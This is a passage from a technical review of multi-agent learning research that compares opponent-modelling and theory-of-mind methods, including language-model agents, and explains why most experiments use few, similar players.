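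MBOM learns a simulator of the game and a basic model of the opponent. It uses the simulator to find the opponent's best reply to the ego agent, then trains a copy of the opponent model to make that reply. Repeating this gives models at successive levels of reasoning. MBOM mixes them, giving more weight to those that better predict the opponent's recent actions. Each level needs its own model, so computation grows in proportion to the number of levels. Adding a second level to the basic model helped against opponents that learned or reasoned, but further levels made little difference, partly because errors accumulate.

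The alternatives were plain PPO, LOLA-DiCE (a later version of LOLA), and two methods that learn how to adapt. Meta-PG trains the ego agent to change its policy to suit the opponent's next policy. Meta-MAPG adds a term for the ego agent's effect on what the opponent learns, much as LOLA does. Both require all opponents to use the same learning algorithm.

In a football game for two, with the ego agent as goalkeeper, the win rates were as follows.

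| Method | Fixed opponent | Naive learner | Reasoning learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA-DiCE | 33.0% | 25.2% | 18.4% |
| Meta-PG | 41.7% | 35.4% | 28.0% |
| Meta-MAPG | 44.4% | 36.6% | 31.1% |
| PPO | 40.6% | 21.5% | 25.8% |
| MBOM | 59.5% | 51.3% | 64.2% |

Yu and colleagues then made the ego agent the prey in a game with three predators. They counted how often the predators touched it in 200-step episodes, and tested each method against ten predator teams of each kind. LOLA-DiCE, Meta-PG and Meta-MAPG all did worse against three reasoning learners than PPO, which does not model other agents. MBOM did substantially better than all four.

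The researchers suggest that LOLA-DiCE can't estimate the gradient of the predators' joint policy accurately enough, because each predator is changing in response to the prey. They also suggest that it is much harder for Meta-PG and Meta-MAPG to anticipate the future joint policy of several reasoning opponents than the future policy of one. They did not test either explanation.

MBOM's success against three predators doesn't show that it would work against many opponents. It treats the predators as a single opponent with one large set of joint actions, and assumes that they cooperate fully. Yu and colleagues say that the computation required rises dramatically as the group of opponents grows. The three predators in a team were also of the same kind, so no team mixed fixed, learning and reasoning opponents.

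### From three players to five

Souly and colleagues varied the number of players directly. They placed one shaping agent among two, three or four naive learners in four games.

- In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 1 more by defecting, but every player who cooperates adds 2 to each of the others' rewards.
- In snowdrift, players can share the cost of clearing a road, and one player is enough to clear it.
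- In the tragedy of the commons, everyone benefits if enough players pay a cost.
- In the stag hunt, a hunt succeeds only if enough players join it, and everyone shares the catch.

SHAPER generally led to higher total rewards for the group than LOLA did. As the number of players rose, both lost their advantage over a group of only naive learners. With three players, SHAPER exploited its co-players in every game, but with more players it did so only in some games. It had the most trouble in the stag hunt and the tragedy of the commons, where cooperation usually benefits players only if a majority takes part.

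All the co-players used the same PPO algorithm, so the decline as N rose from three to five can't come from a greater variety of learning rules. N alone doesn't determine how hard a game is. The tragedy of the commons needed three cooperators whether it had four or five players. If everyone chooses at random, at least three cooperate 31% of the time with four players and 50% of the time with five, so the good outcome is easier to reach by chance in the larger game.

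Adding more shaping agents had mixed effects. In the prisoner's dilemma, group rewards were highest when about a third of the players were shapers, because more shapers than that exploited the remaining naive learners too heavily. In snowdrift, more shapers helped, as they could settle which naive learner would clear the road. In the other two games, two shapers coordinated when there were three players but not when there were more.

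### Advantage Alignment in larger groups

Advantage Alignment, the method of Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, has no simulated learning steps. It works with advantages, which measure how much better an action turns out for an agent than that agent's average in the same situation. If A_i,t is agent i's advantage at step t, the method replaces it during training with

A*_i,t = A_i,t + βγ · (Σ_(k<t) γ^(t−k) A_i,k) · Σ_(j≠i) A_j,t

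where γ discounts older steps and β sets the strength of the shaping. The sum in brackets shows how well agent i has been doing, and the last sum shows how much its current action benefits the others. If things have gone well for the agent, the extra term encourages actions that help the others. If they have gone badly, it encourages actions that harm them. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, this produces something close to tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

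The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, LOLA's shaping term also multiplies the two agents' advantages. Their own version needs less computation, since each additional agent only adds a term to the last sum. But the formula doesn't record which agent caused the ego agent's gains and losses, so after one agent has harmed it, the ego agent becomes more likely to take actions that hurt any of the others too. In a group with both generous and exploitative agents, the policy would need many episodes to learn which agents to treat differently.

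They tested it with seven players in Commons Harvest, where agents eat apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Five copies of the best agent from ten training runs played alongside two exploiters. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a baseline exploiter scores 1, the copies averaged 1.63, while no other method averaged more than 0.94. The chosen agent guarded a bush, ate from it with some restraint and zapped anyone who came near. With a larger β, agents learned to rotate among the bushes, a more generous policy that the exploiters took advantage of.

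The larger group was not very varied. During training, the five current copies played with two earlier versions of themselves, and the test included only two kinds of agent, the copies and the exploiters. Copies also make shaping easier because they share one set of parameters, so one update changes all five. A LOLA agent among independent learners has to influence each one through its actions.

In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) tested larger numbers of agents in InvestESG, a simulation in which companies decide how much to spend on limiting climate change and investors decide which companies to fund. They adjusted the simulation so that selfish choices would leave everyone worse off. Advantage Alignment kept reaching high total wealth as they raised the number of agents to ten. Ordinary learners trained on the sum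 of everyone's rewards failed once there were more than two companies and two investors. All the companies shared one policy and all the investors shared another, so there were only two policies even with ten agents.

The researchers' analysis suggests that part of this success doesn't depend on influencing other learners. Early in training, the networks that estimate future rewards lag behind the improving policies, so estimated advantages tend to be positive. The extra term then acts like a bonus for everyone's gains, and the bonus fades as the estimates catch up. This early push towards cooperation may keep the agents from settling on selfish policies. It would help a group of copies that train together, but it might do little for a single agent among independent learners.

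### Weaker influence or worse estimates

Shaping could weaken in a larger group because the ego agent has less influence over each learner, or because it estimates their learning less accurately. In the prisoner's dilemma of Souly and colleagues, influence can shrink even when the estimates are perfect. Suppose the ego agent cooperates with a probability equal to the share of its m co-players that cooperated in the previous round. A co-player that cooperates raises this probability by 1/m, which adds 2/m to its expected payoff, but cooperating lowers its own payoff by 1.

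| Co-players | Value of the ego agent's response | Net gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The ego agent could strengthen the incentive by responding over several rounds. But its choice affects every co-player equally, so it can't reward or punish one without doing the same to the rest.

SHAPER's results fit this explanation better than LOLA's do. SHAPER doesn't estimate anyone's gradient, yet it also did worse as players were added, so errors in gradient estimates can't be the only cause. Weaker influence is a likely cause, though SHAPER also has to search for a good strategy, and more learners make its results noisier. SHAPER usually did better than LOLA, which suggests that estimation errors add to LOLA's difficulties.

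The predator-prey results suggest that bad estimates are a more likely cause than lost influence. If the ego agent had only lost its influence, LOLA's shaping term would shrink towards zero and LOLA would perform like an ordinary learner. It did worse, which requires a shaping term that points in the wrong direction. Meta-PG gives clearer evidence because it is designed to anticipate opponents but not to influence them, so a loss of influence can't explain its poor result. It did slightly better than PPO against one reasoning learner in football and worse against three in predator-prey. This comparison is confounded because the game changed along with the number of opponents, and LOLA-DiCE was already behind PPO against a single reasoning learner.

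On this evidence, weaker influence is the more likely reason for SHAPER's decline, while worse estimates more likely explain why three methods fell behind PPO in Yu and colleagues' experiments. A more direct test would be to give LOLA its co-players' exact gradients and then add players, much as Sun and colleagues gave DOMAC its opponents' true policies. Any decline that remained could not come from estimation error. Repeating the test with co-players that use different learning rules would show the added effect of variety, which none of these experiments measured.

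## Theory of mind in groups of language-model agents

Most of the agents described so far learned to predict others by playing the same game many times. A large language model, a neural network trained on a vast amount of text, can attempt this without that practice. In a written prompt, a program describes the game, asks the model what the other agents intend, and asks for a move.

*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) includes such a prompt for a version of Overcooked in which two cooks make burritos. The prompt explains the recipes, states that the teammate can't communicate, and instructs the model to infer the teammate's intent from its position, what it is holding and which stations are nearby.

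*ProAgent* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the design behind this prompt. At each decision, a program turns the state of the kitchen into sentences and adds the rules, the permitted skills and some worked examples. The language model writes an analysis of the scene, predicts the teammate's intention and picks a skill, such as filling a dish with soup. If the skill is impossible at that moment, the model works out why and plans again. A path-finding program then turns the skill into steps. ProAgent also records its predictions. When a prediction is wrong, ProAgent either replaces the stored intention with the teammate's actual behaviour or marks it as wrong, and the model receives the corrected record next time.

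The researchers compared ProAgent with five agents that had trained by self-play or with a population of partners, pairing every agent with all the others in five kitchens. ProAgent had the highest average score in all five kitchens as the first player and in three as the second player. In one kitchen, they also tested versions with parts of the design removed. A version that chose a skill directly scored 100, one that analysed the scene first scored 184, and the full version, which also predicted the teammate's intention, scored 204. Predicting the teammate's intention therefore accounted for 20 of the 104 points gained.

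### Hypotheses about each opponent

ProAgent commits to one guess at a time. *Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to write several competing hypotheses about another agent's strategy and test them. In one of the paper's games, players collect resources that stand for rock, paper or scissors and then duel. After each duel, the agent goes through five steps.

1. It works out what the opponent played from its own choice and its reward.
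2. It raises the score of each hypothesis that predicted this correctly and lowers the others.
3. It writes a new hypothesis, with the best old ones in view.
4. It predicts the opponent's next choice under the newest hypothesis and each of the five best.
5. It chooses a counter.

The score V of a hypothesis changes by the rule

V ← V + 0.3 · (r − V)

where r is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The agent accepts a hypothesis when its score reaches 0.7, and stops generating new ones while the score stays there. Starting from 0, correct predictions raise the score to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76, so acceptance takes four in a row. One wrong prediction then cuts the score to 0.23. Old evidence fades quickly, which suits opponents that change strategy. It suits erratic opponents less well, because a hypothesis that is right 80% of the time has an average score of only 0.6.

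Each update takes eight calls to the language model until the agent accepts a hypothesis, and two calls per update after that. The agent keeps separate hypotheses and scores for each opponent, so accepting one for each of seven opponents takes at least 28 correct predictions.

Cross and colleagues tested the agent for five episodes in each of 30 scenarios from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games. It earned more than every alternative in all nine scenarios of the two-player duelling game. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a reinforcement learner called OPRE did better overall, possibly because it collected resources more efficiently.

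An eight-player version of the duelling game keeps N fixed while the mix of strategies changes.

| The seven opponents | Average reward |
|---|---|
| All play the same strategy | 21.8, 24.9 or 32.1, depending on the strategy |
| Rock, paper and scissors players together | 13.3 |
| Two thirds play one strategy, one third switch to another | 16.2, 11.6 or −2.6, depending on the majority |

The agent earned less in every mixed population than in any uniform one, but harder inference may not be the cause. In the last row, the minority switch after two duels to the strategy that beats the obvious counter to the majority. If most opponents play rock, for example, the agent should play paper, so the minority play scissors. These populations therefore add a second type of opponent, but that type also changes its behaviour and exploits the agent's best response to the majority. One very bad episode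 also accounts for much of the −2.6.

The population with all three strategies is a cleaner comparison, although its standard error is 6.9. Even there, a perfect predictor would probably earn less than in a uniform population. An agent holding paper can profitably duel any of its seven opponents if they all play rock, but only some of them if their strategies are mixed.

### One graph for all opponents

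Hypothetical Minds builds a separate account of each opponent, whereas *SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shares part of the account between opponents. Its method, structured opponent modelling, represents an opponent's reasoning as a causal graph, in which arrows connect causes to their effects. At first, arrows lead directly from everything the agent can observe to the opponent's action. After each round, the language model suggests what the opponent may have believed or inferred before choosing its action. The method adds these intermediate steps to the graph, merges those that mean the same thing and keeps the ones that recur most often.

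To predict an opponent's next action, the language model works through the graph one step at a time. At each step it receives examples of its earlier reasoning about that opponent, only from rounds in which it predicted the action correctly. All opponents share the graph, but each has its own examples. This compromise resembles a shared network that receives an embedding of each agent.

The researchers tested this with GPT-4o in a game where players choose a number from 1 to 100 and whoever is closest to 80% of the average wins. Against one kind of opponent, GPT-4o alone won 4% of games. Adding the initial graph raised this to 19%, then intermediate steps to 51%, pruning to 54% and the opponent-specific examples to 61%. Most of the improvement came from the shared part.

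They also mixed four kinds of opponent, each using a different reasoning method. Structured opponent modelling won 64% of games against the mixture, compared with an average of 52% against the four kinds separately. In an auction game, it survived 7.4 rounds against the mixture and an average of 8.3 against the separate kinds. It did better against the mixture in the first game and worse in the second, but both differences are about as large as the reported margins of error. All four kinds ran on GPT-4o, so they may have behaved more alike than their names suggest.

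### Knowing what a partner knows

A correct belief about another agent is useful only if it leads to a better action. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures beliefs and actions separately in 300 household tasks. Agents have private information, can't enter every room and can send only a few messages. At the end of an episode, the researchers check whether the agents completed the task and ask each one what another agent knows. The researchers kept only tasks that agents could complete when every agent had all the information.

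The table gives average success rates for four of the seven models they tested.

| Model | Standard tasks completed | Standard belief tests passed | Hard tasks completed | Hard belief tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

None of the seven models completed any hard task in all three attempts. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often state what a partner knows without being able to use it. Results on the standard tasks support this less well, since both Gemini models did better at completing tasks than at passing belief tests. How the researchers generated the hard tasks may have widened the gap between task and belief results. A program wrote new tasks from examples, and 90% of the examples for the hard set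 were tasks that earlier models had failed, compared with 80% for the standard set. This process selects for tasks that are hard to complete but does not select for hard questions about beliefs.

In one failed episode, an agent knew which cabinet a picture frame belonged in but worked on other things for 15 turns. A second agent guessed the wrong cabinet and sent a third there with the frame. The first agent shared what it knew only as the episode was ending. The researchers examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to breakdowns of this general kind, such as withholding information or asking a partner to enter a room it was barred from.

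These scores are for models available by May 2026, and newer models may do better. The scores are also weak evidence about larger groups, since 298 of the 300 tasks have only two or three agents.

### Why copies mispredict each other

In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied a difficulty that arises even with two agents and no private information. Two copies of one language model have ten steps to take eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table. They act at the same time and can't communicate. In the competitive setting, an agent takes a ball only if the other reaches for a different one. In the cooperative setting, both must reach for the same ball. In the mixed setting, each rule applies to four of the balls. The agents' prompts differ only in a label, "Leader" or "Follower".

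An agent using ReAct, the simplest method, reasons about the scene without modelling the other agent. An agent using classic theory of mind compares its earlier predictions with what happened, predicts the other agent's next action and chooses a best response. The researchers also adapted ProAgent and Hypothetical Minds so that each produced its predictions and action in a single response.

In their own method, Theory of Scene, an agent chooses its part without predicting what the other agent will do. It decides whether each target should be shared, divided or worked through in stages, puts the targets in an order that both agents can derive, and uses its label (Leader or Follower) to find its own part. For example, both agents might take the balls in the order listed, with the Leader starting on the first half and the Follower on the second.

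The table shows how often each team finished. For methods that predict the other agent's next target, it also shows how often the prediction was correct after the first step.

| Method | Competitive: finished | Cooperative: finished | Mixed: finished | Competitive: predicted | Cooperative: predicted | Mixed: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% | – | – | – |
| Classic theory of mind | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% | 30.5% | 91.5% | 56.2% |
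| ProAgent | 68.7% | 72.0% | 34.7% | 30.3% | 78.4% | 49.0% |
| Hypothetical Minds | 66.0% | 62.0% | 47.3% | 29.6% | 73.9% | 44.4% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.3% | – | – | – |

Predictions were least accurate where the agents had to divide the targets, and seeing the other agent's past moves did not help. Hypothetical Minds was right 43.1% of the time on the first competitive step and less often on later steps, even though fewer targets then remained to choose from.

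The reason is that copies can make their own predictions wrong by acting on them. Suppose a red ball and a blue ball are left, and each agent predicts that the other will take the red one. Both reach for the blue ball and collide, so both predictions are wrong. If each then expects the other to choose blue again, both reach for red and collide again. The prediction fails whenever both copies avoid the target they expect the other to choose. If the task instead requires them to choose the same ball, the same prediction comes true because both act on it. The accuracy figures therefore depend heavily on what the task requires agents to do with a prediction, and less on how well they understand each other.

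Randomness in the models' output sometimes separates the copies, but it has a limit. If two agents choose independently from the same probabilities over m targets, they pick different targets with probability at most 1 − 1/m. The chance of clearing eight balls in four steps, the fewest possible, is then at most

7/8 · 5/6 · 3/4 · 1/2 ≈ 0.27

Better reasoning can't raise this limit unless the agents use something that distinguishes them. When Yuan and colleagues removed the labels and switched off random sampling, even Theory of Scene finished only 0.7% of competitive episodes. It finished 92.7% with the labels "A0" and "A1", and all of them with "Leader" and "Follower".

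Theory of Scene also had the advantage of a prompt with rules that fit these kinds of target, so the researchers gave classic theory of mind the same instructions. Its success rate rose to 88.7% in the competitive setting and 78.7% in the mixed one, but fell to 68.7% in the cooperative one. This suggests that the prediction step itself does some harm, because each agent still acts on its private prediction instead of the shared rule.

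An agent can also benefit from predicting a copy of itself. In Overcooked, where work passes through stages, agents using the three theory-of-mind methods delivered 36% to 49% more dishes than agents using ReAct, after adjusting for recipe difficulty.

### A hundred agents and one resource

Yuan and colleagues studied larger groups with GovSim, a game in which agents share a pool of a renewable resource, such as fish in a lake. The pool holds up to 100 units. In each of 12 rounds, every agent privately chooses a whole number of units to harvest, and the remainder doubles, up to the 100-unit limit. If the pool falls below 5 units, it collapses. A full pool can supply 50 units a round indefinitely, or 10 each for five agents.

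With 100 agents, each one had 99 others to predict.

| Method | Other agents named in a prediction | Decisions lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical Minds | 92 | 48% |
| Classic theory of mind | 26 | 37% |
| ProAgent | 6 | 7% |

When a response exceeded the length limit or the program could not read it, a default move replaced the agent's decision. In the ball-collecting task, with teams of two to five, all three methods had named every other agent in their predictions. With 100 agents, they either had many decisions replaced by default moves or left most of the group out of their predictions.

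Naming few agents had its own drawback. In the first round of one version of the game, more than a fifth of the agents using classic theory of mind or ProAgent asked for at least half the pool. They expected the others to harvest heavily and tried to harvest first. Agents using Hypothetical Minds asked for less as the group grew.

The percentages of lost decisions depend on the set-up. The agents ran on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, with its thinking mode disabled and a limit of 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) per response. An agent that predicts 99 others in one response has about 83 tokens for each, with none left for its own move. A frontier model with a higher limit would probably lose fewer decisions. Predicting each agent in a separate call would also avoid the limit, but a group of 100 would then need 9,900 calls per round. Either way, the computation grows with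 the number of agents the method describes individually.

The experiment provides evidence about the number of agents (N), but not the number of agent types (K). All 100 agents were copies of one model using the same method, so an agent could in principle have used one prediction for all of them. That would not work in a population of many types, and the experiment can't show how much harder prediction would be there.

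The researchers also measured how long the pool lasted in groups of 5 to 100 agents. Performance under every method except Theory of Scene fell as the group grew and had nearly collapsed by 50 agents. Theory of Scene held steady up to 20 agents in two of the three versions of the game, and with 50 agents its pool lasted for more than half the rounds.

However, the task itself became harder, because the pool stayed at 100 units.

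| Agents | Sustainable harvest per agent |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10 units |
| 20 | 2.5 units |
| 50 | 1 unit |
| 100 | 0.5 units |

With 100 agents, the pool can stay full only if some of them harvest nothing, for example if half take one unit and half take none, so identical agents again have to divide into different roles. A single agent can also empty the pool, so even rare mistakes add up as N grows. ReAct also collapsed, although it doesn't predict other agents, so failed predictions can't be the only cause. A pool of 20 units per agent would have removed the division problem by keeping the sustainable share at ten.

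### When a different partner helps

If copies of a model fail because they reason alike, a partner that reasons differently should help. Yuan and colleagues tested this in the ball-collecting task by pairing the main model with either Gemma-4-26B, a capable model from another family, or Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller and weaker relative. The table shows how often pairs using classic theory of mind finished the task.

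| Pair | Competitive | Cooperative | Mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen3.5-35B | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% | 71.1% |
| Two Gemma-4-26B | 66.7% | 100.0% | 67.3% | 78.0% |
| Two Qwen3.5-9B | 60.0% | 71.3% | 18.7% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Gemma-4-26B | 78.7% | 97.3% | 75.3% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-9B | 81.3% | 81.3% | 36.0% | 66.2% |

Replacing one copy of the main model with Gemma raised average success from 71.1% to 83.8%. Gemma's own ability may explain part of that gain, since two copies of Gemma scored 78.0%, but the mixed pair did better than either pair of copies. With the weaker partner, average success fell to 66.2%, which is still above the midpoint (about 61%) between the scores for two copies of the main model and two copies of the weaker one.

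The competitive results fit the explanation best. Both mixed pairs divided the targets more successfully than the corresponding pairs of copies, even when one partner was the weaker model. In the cooperative setting, where there is no symmetry to break, the performance of both mixed pairs fell between that of the corresponding pairs of copies.

Giving agents different methods can have the same effect even when they use the same model. Two copies of the main model finished 40.7% of competitive episodes when both used ReAct and 72.7% when both used classic theory of mind. When the Leader used ReAct and the Follower used theory of mind, they finished 97.3%. The Leader may take the most obvious target while the Follower predicts this and chooses another. When they swapped methods, they finished only 74.0%, so the benefit also depended on which agent did the predicting.

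In these two-agent teams, increasing the number of types from one to two can make prediction easier, but a larger group of many types could still be harder to predict.

Some differences between agents do more harm than good. Yuan and colleagues showed two copies of an agent the same balls in opposite orders, so a different ball seemed the obvious choice to each. With classic theory of mind, competitive success rose from 72.7% to 85.3%, but cooperative success fell from 86.7% to 1.3%.

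## Why most experiments have only a few players

Most of the experiments described so far that varied the types of agent used only two agents at a time, and most of those with larger groups filled them with copies. The rest of the field is similar. In 2017, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues wrote that most algorithms use few agents because interacting with many causes so many complications. In *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022) found that most studies still used two-player games, and warned that a policy could overfit to the one other agent it played against.

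More recent surveys mostly agree. *Scaling Up Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large Agent Teams and Long-Horizon Tasks* (Geng, Pateria and colleagues, June 2026) reviewed about 120 papers from 2015 to 2024 and concluded that most research in the field deals with fairly small problems, meaning either few agents or short tasks. The table combines the ranges from that survey with those from *Adaptability in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Hady and colleagues, 2025) and details of the experiments already described.

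| Environment | Agents per episode | Types among the other agents | Held-out agents in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 2 | One | In some studies |
| Overcooked | 2–4, usually 2 | One, if there is a single partner | In many studies |
| Hanabi, a cooperative card game | 2–5 | Varies by study | Possible, but not standard |
| Level-based foraging | 2–9 in the experiments above | Up to four in the tests of GPL | In some studies |
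| Predator-prey | 4–7 in the experiments above | One kind of learner per team in the tests of MBOM | In some studies |
| Football | 2–22 | One in the tests of MIX | Not in the tests of MIX |
| StarCraft battles | 2–27 on the learners' side | Several kinds of unit | One new teammate in the tests of MetaMind |
| Diplomacy, a board game | 7 | Varies by study | Varies by study |
| Melting Pot | 2–16, often about 8 | One or more | In its test scenarios, except those that fill every seat with copies of one tested policy |

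Hu and colleagues list 45 environments, of which nine can hold more than a hundred agents and 29 hold at most eight. They label more than half of the 29 smaller ones as heterogeneous, but only two of the nine largest. This is indirect evidence of how much the agents' policies differ, because the label covers differences in roles and bodies, and agents with identical bodies can still follow different policies.

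Some large simulations have variety, though less than their size suggests. Smallville, a simulated town, has 25 characters with their own jobs and relationships, but one language model controls them all. In Neural MMO, a survival game, agents can belong to species whose members share one set of policy parameters, so K is the number of species, however many agents there are.

Identical agents are popular partly because they learn faster. Wong and colleagues explain that identical agents can share one policy, so the experimenter has only one to train. They also cite early results in which teams of different agents learned more slowly at first but did better in the end.

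### Building the partners

Someone has to write or train ten policies before an experiment can include ten types of partner. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) used four training algorithms to produce varied partners for OvercookedV2 and wrote four families of rule-based partners by hand. In their benchmark, the ego agent trains with the learned partners and is tested with the hand-written ones.

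The need to train each policy limits K more directly than N. Once ten policies exist, an experimenter can fill extra seats with them without further training. However, a policy trained in a two-player kitchen has never shared a stove with three other cooks, and it may not even accept observations of them. An experimenter who wants both two-player and five-player tests may therefore have to train each type twice.

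The experiments by Jing and colleagues suggest that researchers also have reason to stay with two players because the two-player problem is still hard. They tested two methods that had worked well in single-agent tasks. Both use a transformer that reads the history of play and is supposed to adapt without further training. With unfamiliar partners, the transformers often did worse than random baselines and showed no clear improvement over many episodes. Each partner kept a fixed policy throughout, so the partner's adaptation could not confuse the results. Adding more partners would have made the failure harder to diagnose.

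### Counting the test matches

The number of possible matches grows much faster than the number of policies. Ten policies can fill two seats in 10² = 100 ways and five seats in 10⁵ = 100,000 ways. If the seats are interchangeable, there are 55 and 2,002 combinations. If each combination needs five one-minute episodes, the two-seat test takes about eight hours on a single machine. The five-seat test takes 347 days, or about a week if the seats are interchangeable.

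*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) describes a typical two-player test. The agent played five episodes with each of 12 held-out partners from each of two starting positions, for a total of 12 × 2 × 5 = 120 episodes. With a team of five, the same plan would cover 12⁴ combinations of partners and five starting positions, and would need 12⁴ × 5 × 5 = 518,400 episodes.

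Researchers can run a random sample of matches instead of every combination. Like DOMAC's samples of joint actions, this can give a good estimate of the average but may miss rare failures. If one combination in a thousand makes the ego agent fail, 120 randomly chosen matches will include none of these combinations 89% of the time. In the two-player test, the ego agent plays ten episodes with every partner, so researchers will see any partner that always causes failure.

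### Several hidden strategies at once

Inferring strategies also becomes less mathematically convenient with more opponents. *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Nguyen, Seo and Wang, 2026) studies two-player games in which the ego agent sees only part of each play, such as poker hands that end before anyone shows their cards. One of its methods estimates how often the opponent uses each strategy in a library of candidates, 48 for a small poker game and 60 for a negotiation game. This avoids the problem, described earlier, of becoming certain of a single wrong strategy. The experiments therefore combine a fairly large K with an N of 2.

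With one opponent, the probability of each observation is a weighted sum of the numbers that describe the opponent's strategy. The fit to the data therefore has no local peaks lower than the best fit, so a program that keeps improving its estimate will approach the best one. Nguyen and colleagues note that this may not hold with several unknown opponents, because the probability then depends on their strategies multiplied together.

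A small example shows how. Two opponents each secretly decide whether to put a coin in a box, with probabilities x and y, and the ego agent sees only the total. If it always finds exactly one coin, the best estimate maximises

x(1 − y) + y(1 − x)

This equals 1 if the first opponent always pays and the second never does, or the reverse. Halfway between these two explanations, at x = y = 0.5, it equals only 0.5. The slope there is zero in both x and y, so a program that starts from this natural first guess and follows the slope never moves. Starting from several random points would solve the problem here, but a real game has far more unknowns.

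Larger games can be difficult even with one opponent. In the bigger version of the negotiation game, one player can face 59,130 distinct situations. The method that Ganzfried tested in Kuhn poker was impractical at this size, and some attempts to fit a model had not finished after six days. Nguyen and colleagues' second method, which needs no library, considers only the situations that past observations allow. In the two games where they could compare the methods, the second method was on average 32 times faster when the learner moved second and 269 times faster when it moved first.

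### What an equilibrium guarantees

Two-player poker also gives researchers a clear standard of good play. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average payoff against any opponent. For example, a player who chooses rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability breaks even on average, whatever the other player does. Researchers can therefore check whether an agent that models its opponent earns more than this minimum.

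The guarantee no longer holds with three players. Suppose each player chooses heads or tails. If all three match, nobody gains or loses. Otherwise, the odd one out loses 2 points and each of the others gains 1. In one equilibrium, everyone chooses at random and averages 0 points. The table shows what happens to an ego agent that follows this strategy when the others do not.

| What the other two do | Ego agent's average payoff |
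|---|---|
| Both choose at random | 0 |
| Both always choose heads | −1 |
| One always chooses heads and the other tails | +1 |

The ego agent loses to a pair that always matches, even if the pair never planned to work together. No other strategy guarantees the ego agent more than −1 either. If it modelled the others, it would soon learn to choose heads too and break even.

This game also has an equilibrium in which everyone always chooses heads and another in which everyone always chooses tails. If the ego agent follows the first while the other two follow the second, it loses 2 points every round, even though each player is using an equilibrium strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, players who follow different equilibria still get the guaranteed payoff.

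With three or more players, an experimenter who knows everyone's policy can still compare the ego agent with a best response, but the comparison applies only to that line-up. Rankings have a similar problem. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the high score* that rating systems such as Elo, used in chess, rely mainly on the results of pairwise matches. Averages of such results can mislead when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because each player's rating then depends on how many of the others took part.

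The missing guarantee helps explain why poker researchers prefer two players, but not why most Overcooked kitchens have only two cooks. Overcooked is cooperative, so even with two players, playing an equilibrium strategy doesn't protect a player from a bad partner.

### One agent's share of the score

The ego agent's performance is harder to measure in a large team. Suppose the team's score is the sum of its members' contributions, each of which varies independently from episode to episode with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that a better agent model raises the ego agent's mean contribution by 0.2. In a team of N agents, the score has a standard deviation of √N, so the experimenter needs about 200N episodes with each version of the ego agent for the improvement to equal two standard errors.

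| Agents in the team | Episodes per version | Episodes × agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 800 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 2,000,000 |

If the time to simulate an episode is proportional to the number of agents, the total computation grows with the square of that number. A test with 100 agents then takes 2,500 times as much computation as a test with two.

Some of this noise is avoidable. In games with individual scores, the experimenter can look at the ego agent's score alone. In a team game, a "difference reward" compares the team's score with what it would have been if the ego agent had taken some default action. Wong and colleagues write it as

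D_i = G(z) − G(z − z_i)

where G is the team's score, z is everything the agents did, and z − z_i is the same with agent i's part replaced by the default. If the other agents would have contributed the same amount either way, their noise cancels. The cancellation is less complete when they react to the ego agent, as they do in most games where modelling them is worthwhile.

A difference reward can also misrepresent teamwork. If either of two robots could have opened a door alone, removing one makes no difference, so neither gets any credit. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, avoids this by averaging an agent's contribution over all the groups it could have joined. Tešić and colleagues note that this requires a lot of computation because there are so many groups. A team of five has 32 subgroups, counting the empty one, and a team of 20 has more than a million.

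Learning also adds noise because, as Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe, agents that learn at the same time disturb one another whenever they try out new actions. If each does this in 10% of steps, an agent with one fellow learner is disturbed in 10% of steps, and an agent with nine is disturbed in 61%. This affects experiments in which all agents learn, but not those with a frozen partner pool.

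### The appeal of familiar games

A small, well-known game makes a new method easier to compare with older ones. For example, Nguyen and colleagues tested their methods against three earlier ones in a standard poker game. But comparisons are often less exact than they look. Geng and colleagues found that researchers who use the same environment often choose different scenarios or report different measures.

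Researchers can make a game much harder without adding players. In two-player Kuhn poker, two or three numbers are enough to describe a player's strategy. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, a full-sized version of poker, has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states, according to Hernandez-Leal and colleagues.

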